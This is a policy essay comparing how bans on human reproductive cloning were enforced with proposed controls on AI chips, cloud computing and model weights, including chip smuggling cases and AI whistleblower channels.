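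On 27 December 2002 Boisselier announced that a cloned girl, Eve, had been born the day before. An FDA official told Fox News that the fundamental question was where the embryo had been implanted. If Clonaid had done all its work abroad, the agency could probably do nothing, even if the mother had given birth in America. Clonaid promised a DNA test but never released a result, saying the parents feared losing custody of the child. One critic quoted by PBS (2003) pointed out that a junior high school student could have collected the samples. The company later claimed 13 cloned babies, again without evidence.

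Severino Antinori, who ran a fertility clinic in Rome, and Panos Zavos, a fertility specialist in Kentucky, knew far more about human embryos. They planned together to clone children for infertile couples, then fell out. According to the Congressional Research Service, Antinori claimed three early pregnancies in 2002, two in Russia and one in an Islamic country. Zavos disputed the claim. In January 2004 Zavos said he had put a cloned embryo into a woman's womb, and two weeks later he said the pregnancy had failed. Neither man proved that he had started a cloned pregnancy.

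The FDA could do little about Zavos and Antinori, because Zavos said he was working outside the United States and Antinori was based in Italy. On 28 March 2001, the day Zavos testified to a House subcommittee about his plans, the FDA wrote to research organisations that anyone who wanted to clone a human being had to apply first, and that it would refuse while major safety questions remained (FDA, 2001).

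### A ban by letter

No law explicitly gave the FDA power over cloning. The agency regulates products such as drugs, but has no general authority over how doctors treat patients. According to California Healthline's *FDA Authority to Restrict Cloning Debatable*, the FDA argued that a cloned embryo was a biological product for treating infertility, and also a drug, because pregnancy affects the functions of a woman's body.

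Elizabeth Price Foley, the law professor who wrote the 1998 article under the name Price, called this position "undefendable". Richard Merrill, a former chief counsel of the FDA, was less harsh, telling the President's Council on Bioethics in *Biotechnology and Public Policy* (2003) that the argument was "something of a stretch", though perhaps a legitimate one. Congress had probably been thinking of drugs for people who already exist. If the embryo is the drug, a worry about the future child's health becomes a worry about the drug's safety, which makes little sense. The agency had also never issued a formal rule and invited comments on it, so a court would have had less reason to defer to its reading of the law. The agency's case has probably weakened since 2024, when the Supreme Court ended such deference on unclear statutes.

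In *Regulating (for the Benefit of) Future Persons*, Javitt and Hudson offered the FDA a better argument. They compared cloning to gene therapy, which the agency already regulated, since both put new genetic material into a cell. They also argued that drug law protects people not yet born. Congress had strengthened that law in 1962 after thalidomide, a drug for nausea, injured children in the womb.

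The FDA never had to defend its claim of authority in court. Alta Charo, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin, observed that an agency that claims authority has it in practice until somebody challenges the claim and wins. None of the likely challengers wanted to sue. Boisselier said she was reluctant to, and Zavos had gone abroad. The biotechnology industry supported the FDA, probably because it feared that Congress would otherwise pass a broad law that also stopped stem cell research. Javitt and Hudson concluded that the agency had succeeded in deterring would-be cloners, "at least publicly". That qualification matters because a clinic that cloned in secret would have gone unnoticed.

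The legal penalty can't have been the main deterrent. Price lists a fine of up to $500 and a year in prison for breaking the rules on biological products, though other civil and criminal penalties might have applied. An established fertility clinic would have worried more about losing its reputation and lawful business, but Clonaid had no medical reputation or patients to lose.

The FDA's ban also depended on cloning being dangerous. Merrill recalled that a senior official had told Congress that the agency would not withhold approval if it had no questions about a project's safety or effectiveness. So if scientists ever made cloning safe, the ban would end without any change in the law.

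### State, national and international law

Congress came close to banning human cloning. The House of Representatives approved a ban on all human cloning in 2001 and again in the next Congress, but the Senate could not agree on whether to let scientists clone embryos for stem cells. Some states passed their own bans. The New Atlantis' *State Laws on Human Cloning* counts seven states that forbid all human cloning and ten that forbid it only for producing children. Most other states have no law against human cloning.

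Some of these laws had gaps. California's first statute, from 1997, covered only the use of human eggs, so a scientist who put a human nucleus into a cow's egg would not have broken it. The state closed this gap in 2002. Indiana can revoke the licence of a hospital that allows cloning, but a private laboratory may face no penalty. Louisiana let its ban expire in 2003. No cloner is known to have moved there afterwards, but this is weak evidence about the ban's effect because the FDA claimed authority over the whole country.

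By 2002, 19 other countries had signed a Council of Europe protocol against creating a person genetically identical to another, living or dead. Britain had its own ban, and Germany forbade all research on human embryos. France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty, but governments disagreed about stem cell research, much as the Senate had. In March 2005 the United Nations General Assembly settled for a nonbinding declaration that called on countries to prohibit human cloning. It passed by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions.

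Determined cloners therefore had many places to go. The National Research Council's *Scientific and Medical Aspects of Human Reproductive Cloning* (2002) predicted that a voluntary moratorium was unlikely to work. Scientists had paused research on recombinant DNA in the 1970s, but the people able to do that work agreed on the pause, and most American biologists depended on federal grants, while private fertility clinics did not. The panel thought even a legal ban would probably need substantial penalties to have an impact. The United States never enacted a ban, and still no clone appeared. Either the panel underestimated the taboo, or something else stopped the cloners.

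### How often cloning works

A skin cell uses only some of its genes, and chemical marks on its DNA help keep the others switched off. When a scientist puts the cell's nucleus into an egg, the egg has to reset those marks to develop into a whole animal, but it usually doesn't reset them properly. Samiec (2024), in *Molecular Mechanisms of Somatic Cell Cloning and Other Assisted Reproductive Technologies*, counts 25 cloned mammal species and reports that 0.1% to 5% of the reconstructed eggs led to offspring.

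*Towards Practical Conservation Cloning* notes that the cloning success rate for Dolly can be given as 0.36% or 3.4%, depending on which embryos one counts. The rates below are births per embryo transferred to a surrogate.

| Animals | Embryos | Surrogates | Births | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-tailed macaques, fetal cells (2018) | 79 | 21 | 2 | 2.5% |
| Long-tailed macaques, cells of a gene-edited monkey (2019) | 325 | 65 | 5 | 1.5% |
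| Rhesus monkeys, standard method (2024) | 484 | 96 | 1 | 0.2% |
| Rhesus monkeys, new method (2024) | 11 | 7 | 1 | 9% |
| Dogs, skin cells | 545 | 36 | 10 | 1.8% |
| Pigs (2021–2025) | 367,701 | 2,019 | 7,781 | 2.1% |

The 2018 macaques were the first primates cloned by Dolly's method, some 15 years after Clonaid announced its baby. One of the scientists told Medical Xpress (2018) that the barrier to cloning primates had been broken, but Axios' *Remember Dolly?* (2018) quoted the biologist Robin Lovell-Badge's doubts about a method that produced so few live babies. Both survivors were cloned from the cells of a fetus. Cloning from adult cells is closer to what most customers would want, but the babies the team produced that way lived only a few hours, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2018). *Cloning of a gene-edited macaque monkey by somatic cell nuclear transfer* reports that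 the same method worked a year later with cells from a monkey that had already been born.

Rhesus monkeys were even harder to clone. *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application in monkey somatic cell nuclear transfer* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that 484 cloned embryos were transferred and the only monkey born alive died within a day. The placentas were abnormal, so the team put the inner cells of cloned embryos into the outer layer of ordinary embryos, which forms most of the placenta. One healthy male was born and survived for more than two years. The 9% rate is based on this one birth and doesn't count most of the 113 cloned embryos the team started with.

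These results also show that Antinori's claimed pregnancies, even if real, would have been weak evidence that a cloned baby would be born. In the standard rhesus experiment, 22 surrogates became pregnant, and most of the fetuses died at around 40 days.

Suppose each cloned human embryo had an independent 1.5% chance of leading to a birth, as in the 2019 macaques. A clinic would then need 46 embryos for an even chance of at least one birth and 153 for a 90% chance. If it transferred five embryos to each surrogate, the macaque team's average, it would need about 10 surrogates for an even chance and 31 for a 90% chance. At a hypothetical $100,000 per surrogate, hiring 31 would cost $3.1 million, not including eggs, more than six times what Hunt said he had spent.

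Paying for more attempts can make up for low success rates when eggs and surrogates are easy to get. Companies sell cloned dogs, although the two dog trials in the table, reported in *Live births from urine derived cells*, used 98 egg donors and 36 surrogates to produce eight surviving pups. The pig eggs used in *Factors Influencing the Production Efficiency of Cloned Pigs* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came from a slaughterhouse. A human cloner would have to persuade dozens of women to take hormones and have eggs removed, or to carry pregnancies that would mostly fail. A sect with 55,000 members might find volunteers, but an ordinary clinic would struggle.

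Laboratories that weren't trying to produce a child also had trouble. In 2001 the American company Advanced Cell Technology put body-cell nuclei into 19 human eggs, and none developed beyond six cells. The South Korean scientist Hwang Woo Suk announced stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2004 and 2005, but his university found that he had fabricated the results. An Oregon team finally obtained such cells in 2013. Bans on reproductive cloning can't explain these failures, since the work was legal where it took place.

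Difficulty and taboo overlap as explanations, though. Cloning takes a rare skill, and the 2018 monkey study's first author practised for three years. The few people who have it mostly work at public institutions and have careers to lose. Ian Wilmut, who led the team that cloned Dolly, called human cloning unethical. As a result, the people who publicly tried were a chemist with a graduate student, a physicist, and two fertility specialists with no known success in cloning animals. The taboo may have done more by keeping skilled scientists away than the FDA did by inspecting a laboratory that held cow ovaries.

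### Who would want a clone?

Boisselier told a National Academies meeting in 2001 that there was a "huge demand" for cloning, according to California Healthline's *Scientists Tell NAS They Will Proceed with Human Cloning*. She was selling the service, and Hunt is the only customer whose payments are well documented. He wanted his son back, but cloning would have produced a different child with the same genes.

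Infertile couples are the more plausible market. Robertson (2012), in *Why Human Reproductive Cloning Should Not in All Cases be Prohibited*, argued that society should permit cloning as an alternative or supplement to IVF, egg donation and artificial insemination once scientists were confident it was safe. But those treatments already help most of the people Robertson had in mind. Doctors can inject a single sperm into an egg when a man has very few, and donors can supply eggs or sperm. More than 40,000 American babies were born through such methods in 2001. Cloning would mainly appeal to people who can't otherwise have a genetic child and don't want a donor. Nobody seems to have counted them, and many would presumably change their minds after learning the results of cloning monkeys.

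Weak demand explains why there is no cloning industry better than it explains why no clone has been born. One rich and stubborn client would be enough for one attempt, and the Raëlians wanted a clone for religious reasons. But if a birth takes dozens of women and millions of dollars, a handful of interested people may well not manage one.

### Two things that did happen

Many of the same countries prohibited or discouraged heritable genome editing, but He Jiankui did it anyway. His trial produced three children from seven couples. If seven women had each received five cloned embryos, the chance of at least one birth would have been 41% at the 2019 macaque rate and 7% at the standard rhesus rate. A similar taboo therefore failed to stop a technique that was much easier to use.

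However, the taboo against human cloning was stronger than the taboo against editing embryos' genes. In a 1997 television poll, 87% of Americans wanted a ban on human cloning. He Jiankui could hope for admiration that a cloner could not, so the stronger taboo may be part of the reason no human clone is known to have been born.

John Zhang's mitochondrial treatment is even closer to cloning in technique, though the nucleus he moved came from another egg and so did not need the resetting that cloning requires. Doctors abroad kept using such methods after the FDA's letter to him. Private clinics were thus willing and able to move nuclei between eggs when the method worked and patients wanted it, which makes it less likely that the FDA's letters prevented a clone from being born anywhere in the world.

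### What the absence of clones can prove

The absence of known human clones is only weak evidence that enforcement worked. Suppose that without enforcement there would have been five serious attempts to clone a child, each with a 5% chance of success. The chance that all five failed would be 0.95^5, or 77%. If enforcement had prevented every attempt, the chance of no births would be 100%. Someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely beforehand should therefore now consider perfect enforcement only about 1.3 times as likely as no enforcement. These numbers are invented, but the result would be similar for any small number of difficult attempts.

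When few people want to break a ban, or hardly anyone can, the absence of violations is weak evidence that enforcement worked. In the organ trade, by contrast, thousands of patients want a kidney each year and surgeons know how to transplant one, so a complete absence of illegal transplants would be very strong evidence.

A human clone may also have been born in secret. The parents would have good reason to protect the child's privacy, and only comparing the child's DNA with that of the person cloned would prove it. But at the success rates seen in monkeys, a secret birth would probably have required many egg donors and surrogates, any of whom could have talked.

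Researchers could learn more from the number of cloning attempts than from the number of births. If many capable clinics began to clone patients and stopped after a warning, enforcement explains much of why no clone is known to have been born. If clinics tried repeatedly in countries without a ban and failed, the difficulty of cloning is the better explanation. Clonaid moved abroad, beyond the FDA's reach, and still produced no proven clone, which suggests difficulty more than enforcement, but a single disorganised company is a poor test.

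If cloning monkeys became as reliable as IVF and doctors still did not try it on people, difficulty could no longer explain the lack of human clones. Researchers could separate weak demand from fear of punishment or disgrace by asking fertility clinics in countries with and without bans how many patients had requested a clone and why doctors had refused.

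## Which supply controls carry over to AI chips, cloud computing and model weights

Human cloning is so difficult that governments have hardly had to enforce their bans on it. Training a frontier model from scratch is also difficult, but success is more predictable, because anyone with enough chips, money and skill can do it. Modifying a published model costs far less, and running one costs even less, so a government that wanted to stop small developers would have to withhold different things in each case.

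### What a small developer needs

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips. People who write about chip controls usually count in H100s, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 100,000 would have cost around $3 billion. Renting is cheaper for a single project. At an assumed $2 an hour per chip, renting 100,000 H100s for 90 days costs about $430 million, not including staff, data or failed experiments.

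*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) predicts that training runs will cost billions and then tens of billions of dollars, and that no academic group or start-up will be able to pay for the largest ones. A small developer training from scratch would therefore need either a very rich backer or a much cheaper method.

Someone who starts from a published model avoids most of these costs, because the company that trained it has already paid for the computing, collected the data and made the mistakes. By mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations and had published the weights of many of them.

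Running a model takes the least hardware. Barnett reports that the weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, enough to hold such a model. That equipment costs half a million dollars to buy, or $32 an hour to rent at $2 per chip per hour.

Skilled people may be harder to find than chips. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. But AI systems now write much of the software at AI companies, and Barnett worries about models that can do AI research. Such a model could improve training methods while running on only a few chips, and a small developer with a copy would depend much less on scarce staff.

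### Thresholds for duties and for a ban

Current laws use compute thresholds to decide which developers have extra duties. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents (Ansari, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). California's law on frontier models starts at 10^26 operations and also imposes duties, such as reporting safety incidents. Neither law forbids training a model of any size. Both rely on developers' own reports, and Ansari found that the European Union, the United States and Britain had no independent technical means of checking the figures.

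Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, including Barnett, propose a ban. Under their draft agreement, which no government has adopted, the United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits large training runs everywhere. The limit would be lower for further training of existing models than for new models. Smaller runs would need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who would first check the training code. Anyone with a linked group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to keep it in a registered and monitored facility.

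| Training compute | Rule above this amount | Time on 16 H100s | Rent at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Proposed: approval and monitoring | 1 week | $5,600 |
| 10^23 | Proposed: no further training of existing models | 10 weeks | $56,000 |
| 10^24 | Proposed: no training of new models | 2 years | $560,000 |
| 10^25 | EU law: duties | 20 years | $5.6 million |
| 10^26 | California law: duties | 200 years | $56 million |

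The times and costs are based on each chip performing 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed that Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic. At 40% of that speed, both would be 2.5 times as large.

The 16-chip registration limit suits the ban on training new models much better than the ban on modifying existing ones. A developer with 16 unregistered H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 operations, and might well give up or get caught in that time. The same developer could reach the limit for modifying an existing model in ten weeks, and would break the ban if he continued, even though he never had to register his chips.

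A lower limit would be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues think that governments could easily find data centres with 100,000 chips and could probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Their limit is already far stricter than anything a government has tried. A 2023 US executive order required reports on clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. The US government revoked the order in January 2025.

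### Tracking chips from the factory

Governments have the best chance of controlling chips at the factory. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors in them. Two or three companies dominate production of the special memory the chips need, and only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Belfield compares this with the nuclear industry, where each controlled good has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

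Under the draft agreement, inspectors would monitor these factories and follow each new chip until a registered data centre had installed it. Governments would have to give the coalition's technical body 14 days' notice, and get its approval, before anyone moved AI chips. Today, American exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to certain countries. Ansari points out that these controls provide no way to check who uses a chip after the sale, or whether the buyer has sent it on to a third country.

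The chip market has few suppliers, like the market for methamphetamine precursors in 1995, when action against a few rogue companies briefly tripled the drug's price. Chips should be easier to control than precursors in one respect, because home producers could extract precursors from cold medicines and small developers have no equivalent source. Developers could combine weaker chips, but the draft agreement addresses this by measuring a cluster's total capacity. They might also buy from China's growing chip industry, so the control would need China's cooperation.

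However, chips last for years, as ultrasound machines do, so cutting off new supplies would hardly affect a small developer who already had enough chips. The rogue chemical companies also knew whom they were supplying, whereas chip makers mostly sell to lawful customers, and the diversion happens later, among resellers.

### The smuggling cases

American prosecutors have recently pursued some of those resellers. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling in October 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, a later model, between October 2024 and May 2025. He and his company received more than $50 million from China, according to FOX 4's *Feds say Houston-linked ‘Operation Gatekeeper’ broke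 $160M A.I. chip smuggling pipeline*, and he faced up to ten years in prison. The smugglers labeled the chips with a nonexistent brand, SANDKYAN, according to TechRadar's *DoJ takes down sophisticated network smuggling $160m worth of AI chips*. Prosecutors also charged two businessmen, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, who each ran a technology company in the United States (Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025)).

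At $31,000 per chip, $160 million buys about 5,000 H100s. That many chips in one place could perform 10^26 operations, California's threshold, in under eight months. So one small firm handled roughly enough hardware to train a model above the threshold. The chip count would be lower for H200s, which cost more, and the chips may have gone to many different buyers.

On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a small computer company near Los Angeles. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) accuses him of sending more than $300 million worth of servers to China. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that the servers allegedly went through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024, with documents that named permitted buyers. One order was for 27 servers,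 at about $7.6 million. If each server held eight chips, as such servers often do, that order was more than 13 times the size of the largest cluster the draft agreement would leave unregistered.

The largest case concerns servers worth $2.5 billion. Their manufacturer is widely believed to be Super Micro, a California company that prosecutors have not charged. Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor, pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). A third defendant, Steven Chang, lives in Taiwan and remains at large, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

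EconoTimes counts 14 defendants in five such cases. In one, the buyer was a Florida estate agency that had never completed a property deal. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the same pattern each time, in which a front company buys the chips lawfully from an American supplier and intermediaries then divert them.

Prosecutors have done better against chip smugglers than against the organ trade. Hsu pleaded guilty within five months of the last shipment in his case, while the Netcare and Medicus cases lasted nine and almost 17 years. Chip smugglers leave invoices, customs forms and large bank transfers, and several of them lived in the United States. Still, one suspect is abroad and a court has excluded key evidence in one of the cases, problems that also arose in the organ trade. Nobody knows how many smugglers the police have missed,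 so these cases are little help in estimating the chance of punishment.

Smugglers also keep changing their routes. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need a licence unless the buyer had its headquarters in the United States. Ten days later, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) described a CBS News investigation which found that some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to other companies in Southeast Asia. If these Chinese-owned companies count as having American headquarters, exports to them in the five countries would not need a licence under the new rule.

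President Trump also authorised Nvidia to sell some chips to China despite the crackdown, according to TechRadar. Legal sales reduce what smugglers can charge, but they make it harder to persuade resellers that the remaining restrictions matter.

Enforcement against a small developer may be harder than it was in these cases. Every smuggler had to move goods across a border and explain them to customs, whereas a developer in Texas who wants chips for his own use can buy them from a nearby shop or reseller without being asked for a licence.

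### Registers and location checks

A register of owners would cover domestic buyers too, but no international one exists yet. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global register, with identity checks on buyers and a record of each chip's successive owners. Belfield suggests giving every advanced chip a unique number and auditing owners at random. Under the draft agreement, governments would report the location, type and number of chips in every large cluster to the technical body within 120 days, with serial numbers where available, and update the list at least every 90 days. They could compile the list by requiring owners to declare their clusters and by examining distributors' sales records.

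India's register of ultrasound machines is a close precedent for a register of AI chips, but a clinic can still use a registered machine for an illegal fetal sex test. A chip register would have the same weakness, because someone can use the same chips for weather forecasts one week and forbidden AI training the next.

Inspectors would have more time to catch forbidden training in progress than Indian inspectors have to catch a doctor revealing the sex of a fetus. The disclosure takes only a moment, while training can keep a cluster busy for days or months. But larger clusters finish sooner. A thousand H100s could perform 10^24 operations in 12 days, so an owner could easily finish a forbidden run between two quarterly inspections. Scher and colleagues therefore want continuous monitoring at registered sites.

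Inspectors can also be fooled about whether the chips are there. In the Super Micro case, a compliance team counted 2,107 servers in August 2025. Prosecutors say that these were dummies and that the real servers had already gone to China. According to EconoTimes, a recording from that December shows Sun and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers just before a Commerce Department visit. Sun then allegedly answered the inspector's questions while posing as a law firm's assistant.

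A location check would be harder to fool with empty boxes. A trusted computer would send the chip a message, and the chip would reply using a secret key stored inside it. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. A reply within two thousandths of a second means the chip is less than 300 kilometres from the computer. The manufacturer or a regulator would collect the results and investigate any chip that failed to answer.

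Such checks work only if the owner cannot extract the key and the chip has the right software. Scher and colleagues consider remote checks immature and point out that owners could decline to update their chips. A missing response would then be ambiguous, since the chip might be broken, switched off or in another country. Location checks also help more against smuggling than against small developers. If a developer in Ohio has registered his chips in Ohio, even a perfect location check would not show what he is training.

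### What a cloud provider can see

Many small developers would rent chips from cloud companies, which can tell the authorities more than an occasional inspector could. These companies already record which chips a customer uses, for how many hours and with what network connections, because they need this information for billing. Ansari rates these records as usable for enforcement now.

With identity checks, the provider would also verify the customer's name, owners and stated purpose, much as a bank does, and could add up the chip-hours the customer used. Ansari describes a proposal for providers to set warnings at fixed fractions of a compute threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. A warning at a tenth of the proposed limit for new models would come after about 28,000 chip-hours, or $56,000 of rent. The provider could then ask questions, refuse further service or report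 the customer to a regulator.

The 2023 executive order called for identity checks on foreign customers, but it is no longer in force. Ansari considers the checks simple for one company but difficult across the industry. A customer refused by one provider can go to another, perhaps in a country without the rule, and no single provider sees the customer's total purchases. A front company can also pass a paperwork-only check, as the Florida estate agency's purchases suggest.

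Still, cloud providers, like the Israeli insurers that stopped paying for bought kidneys, have a lot to lose and can turn down a customer without proving an offence. A rule for cloud providers would probably stop many developers who lack the money or contacts to get their own chips.

Workload monitoring examines what the chips are doing. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. The researchers tested it on ten kinds of model in a cooperative setting, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work.

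Even 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms if forbidden training were rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 large jobs were forbidden and the software classified 95% of both kinds correctly. It would flag 95 forbidden jobs and 495 lawful ones, so about five in six alarms would be false. In practice the task would be harder, because the software detects training in general, and most training would remain legal.

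Electricity use helps to find large data centres but not small clusters. Training the language model BLOOM drew an average of about 150 kilowatts. Sixteen H100 chips draw about 11 kilowatts, less than many electric car chargers. A power company also can't tell from electricity use whether computers are training AI or running a climate simulation.

Engineers could instead build a meter into each chip to count its operations. In one design that Ansari describes, each chip has 10,000 security blocks, which stop authorising work when the owner's allowance runs out. At up to 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100. The H100 already has performance counters, but its makers intended them for finding faults, and an owner may be able to tamper with them. No working prototype of a secure meter exists. Ansari cites estimates that developing one would take 18 months to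 four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have one.

An inspector could use such a meter much as officials in Kolhapur used the "silent observer", by comparing the operations a chip had performed with those its owner had declared. But answering millions of users' questions can take as many operations as training a model, so the inspector couldn't tell from the total alone which one the owner had done. Scher and colleagues suggest connecting the chips with slow cables, because with the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does. A data centre with slow cables could still run existing models, but training a new one there would be very hard.

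### Chips already sold

Controls on new chips would not cover chips already in use. Barnett expects new chips to be considerably easier to track than existing ones. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, which governments can find, but smuggled chips may not appear in any sales records.

Scher and colleagues argue that old chips are worth searching for even though new ones will soon be far more powerful, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. If the world had the equivalent of ten million H100s and governments found 99.9% of them, 10,000 would remain. A group that controlled all of those could perform 10^26 operations in about four months.

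A small developer could hardly gather 10,000 chips from thousands of scattered owners without attracting attention, but would have a much better chance of finding a few dozen, especially because the draft agreement requires only "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of loose chips. Spreading training over many small sites also weakens any limit on the size of a single cluster. AI chips are usually useful for only a few years, which would help the authorities, but they would have to track new chips throughout that time.

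### Less compute every year

Chips wear out, but researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations (algorithmic progress). Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

If the number of operations needed falls by a factor of r each year, a model that takes C operations today will take C / r^t operations after t years. Someone who can perform L operations will be able to make it after log(C/L) / log(r) years. The table applies this to a model that now takes 10^26 operations.

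| Compute available | r = 3 | r = 10 | r = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (proposed limit for new models) | 4.2 years | 2.0 years | 1.1 years |
| 5 × 10^23 (16 H100s for a year) | 4.8 years | 2.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 3 × 10^22 (one H100 for a year) | 7.3 years | 3.5 years | 2.0 years |

Even at the slowest rate, a group with 16 unregistered chips could train such a model within six years. The model would no longer be at the frontier if large companies were still free to advance, but that would do little to reassure someone who fears what it can do.

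These estimates come from years when companies could experiment freely with more and more chips. Progress would probably slow if a ban stopped large experiments, and Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on better training methods. But progress can also come in sudden jumps that an average doesn't show. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of about seven on its own, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

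Governments could keep lowering the thresholds. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest testing new models regularly and reducing the limit when one reaches a given level of performance with less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and to fewer than two after the second. Each reduction would cover many more owners, most of them harmless, and officials would have to search for smaller clusters.

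Slow progress on secure meters makes this worse. If the meters took five and a half years to develop and deploy, the shortest period Ansari cites, a threefold annual improvement would cut the necessary compute by a factor of about 420 by the time they were in wide use.

### Copies of model weights

Supply controls work worst on model weights. A terabyte of weights fits on an ordinary disk, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer it in a little over two hours. Copying leaves the original intact, so the supplier may not notice. Each recipient can then supply any number of others without running out, whereas a buyer of ephedrine could pass on only what they had.

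A government can therefore control weights only while a few companies hold them. It could ban companies from publishing the most capable models. It could also require them to protect their computers against thieves, since one theft could undo years of controls on chips. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company met the third of five security levels set out by the research organisation RAND. At that level, a company could probably keep out criminal groups and stop dishonest employees.

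Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't stop people from using models whose weights are already public, and their draft tries only to prevent large modifications to them. Barnett similarly points out that if a company says it has deleted a dangerous model, another government can't be sure that no secret copy remains.

The dangerous activity may then be running the model, which most controls on chips would miss. A model that fits on 16 H100s can run on a cluster that the draft does not require to be registered, and Barnett notes that even a few chips can be enough. To prevent that, governments would have to monitor much smaller clusters or limit what people may run on them. Both papers therefore argue that preventing the training of a dangerous model is far easier than containing the model later. But somebody would have to recognise the danger before training, and developers often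 discover what a model can do only afterwards.

### Is computing too general to control?

Sceptics argue that governments can't control computing the way they control uranium. Scientists, hospitals, film studios and games companies all use powerful chips, and a chip performs the same multiplications whatever the purpose. They say a law meant to stop a determined small group would burden millions of lawful users, and the group could still buy chips elsewhere or wait for a method that needs less computing power.

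Supporters reply that they want to control only large concentrations of specialised hardware. AI chips have unusually large, fast memory and circuits for multiplying tables of numbers, so inspectors can tell them from the processors in phones. Very few individuals own $500,000 worth of them. Lawful uses could continue under supervision, as ultrasound scans do in India. The sceptics' argument is therefore weak against controls on training from scratch at today's prices.

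The objection is much stronger against controls on modifying or running a model, because small, ordinary-looking equipment can do both. Belfield concedes that large algorithmic improvements or advances in distributed training would make the case for compute-based controls much weaker. Sceptics and supporters differ mainly on how soon small clusters will be enough, and the estimates of 3 and 60 times a year lead to very different answers.

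There is also the political objection that a system able to track chips and inspect training runs would give governments too much power. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk but think it is smaller than the danger of letting a few people control a superintelligent AI. They propose safeguards such as narrow legal powers and public reporting. Their reply will satisfy only people who share their view of where AI is heading.

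The burden would depend on the size of the limit. A university laboratory with three eight-chip servers in one building would already exceed it, and might have to move them to a monitored data centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues consider this acceptable because many researchers already rent computing that way. If progress forced the limit down to the level of home computers, they doubt that governments could monitor them and think it would be wrong to try.

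## Whether insiders, norms, payment controls and punishment would reach a small AI developer

If a forbidden AI project needs only a few chips, the authorities may not find it unless somebody tells them. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, examined 28 ways for governments to check for banned AI research and concluded that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably work best against secret projects.

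### Where AI workers can report

He Jiankui's American confidants had no obvious office to report to, but people who work in AI now have several. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI models send a report and answer follow-up questions anonymously. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the Commission's AI Office should say within 14 working days whether it can handle a case, and report back within three months, or six in exceptional cases. EU protection against retaliation has covered these reports since 2 August 2026, though some member states may be slow to apply it.

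The United States has no general federal law that protects whistleblowers in private companies, as LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains, although some industries have their own. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused in 2024 to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, although he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. A Senate bill would protect AI workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger even if nobody has broken a law, and in June 2026 two senators proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress had passed neither by late August.

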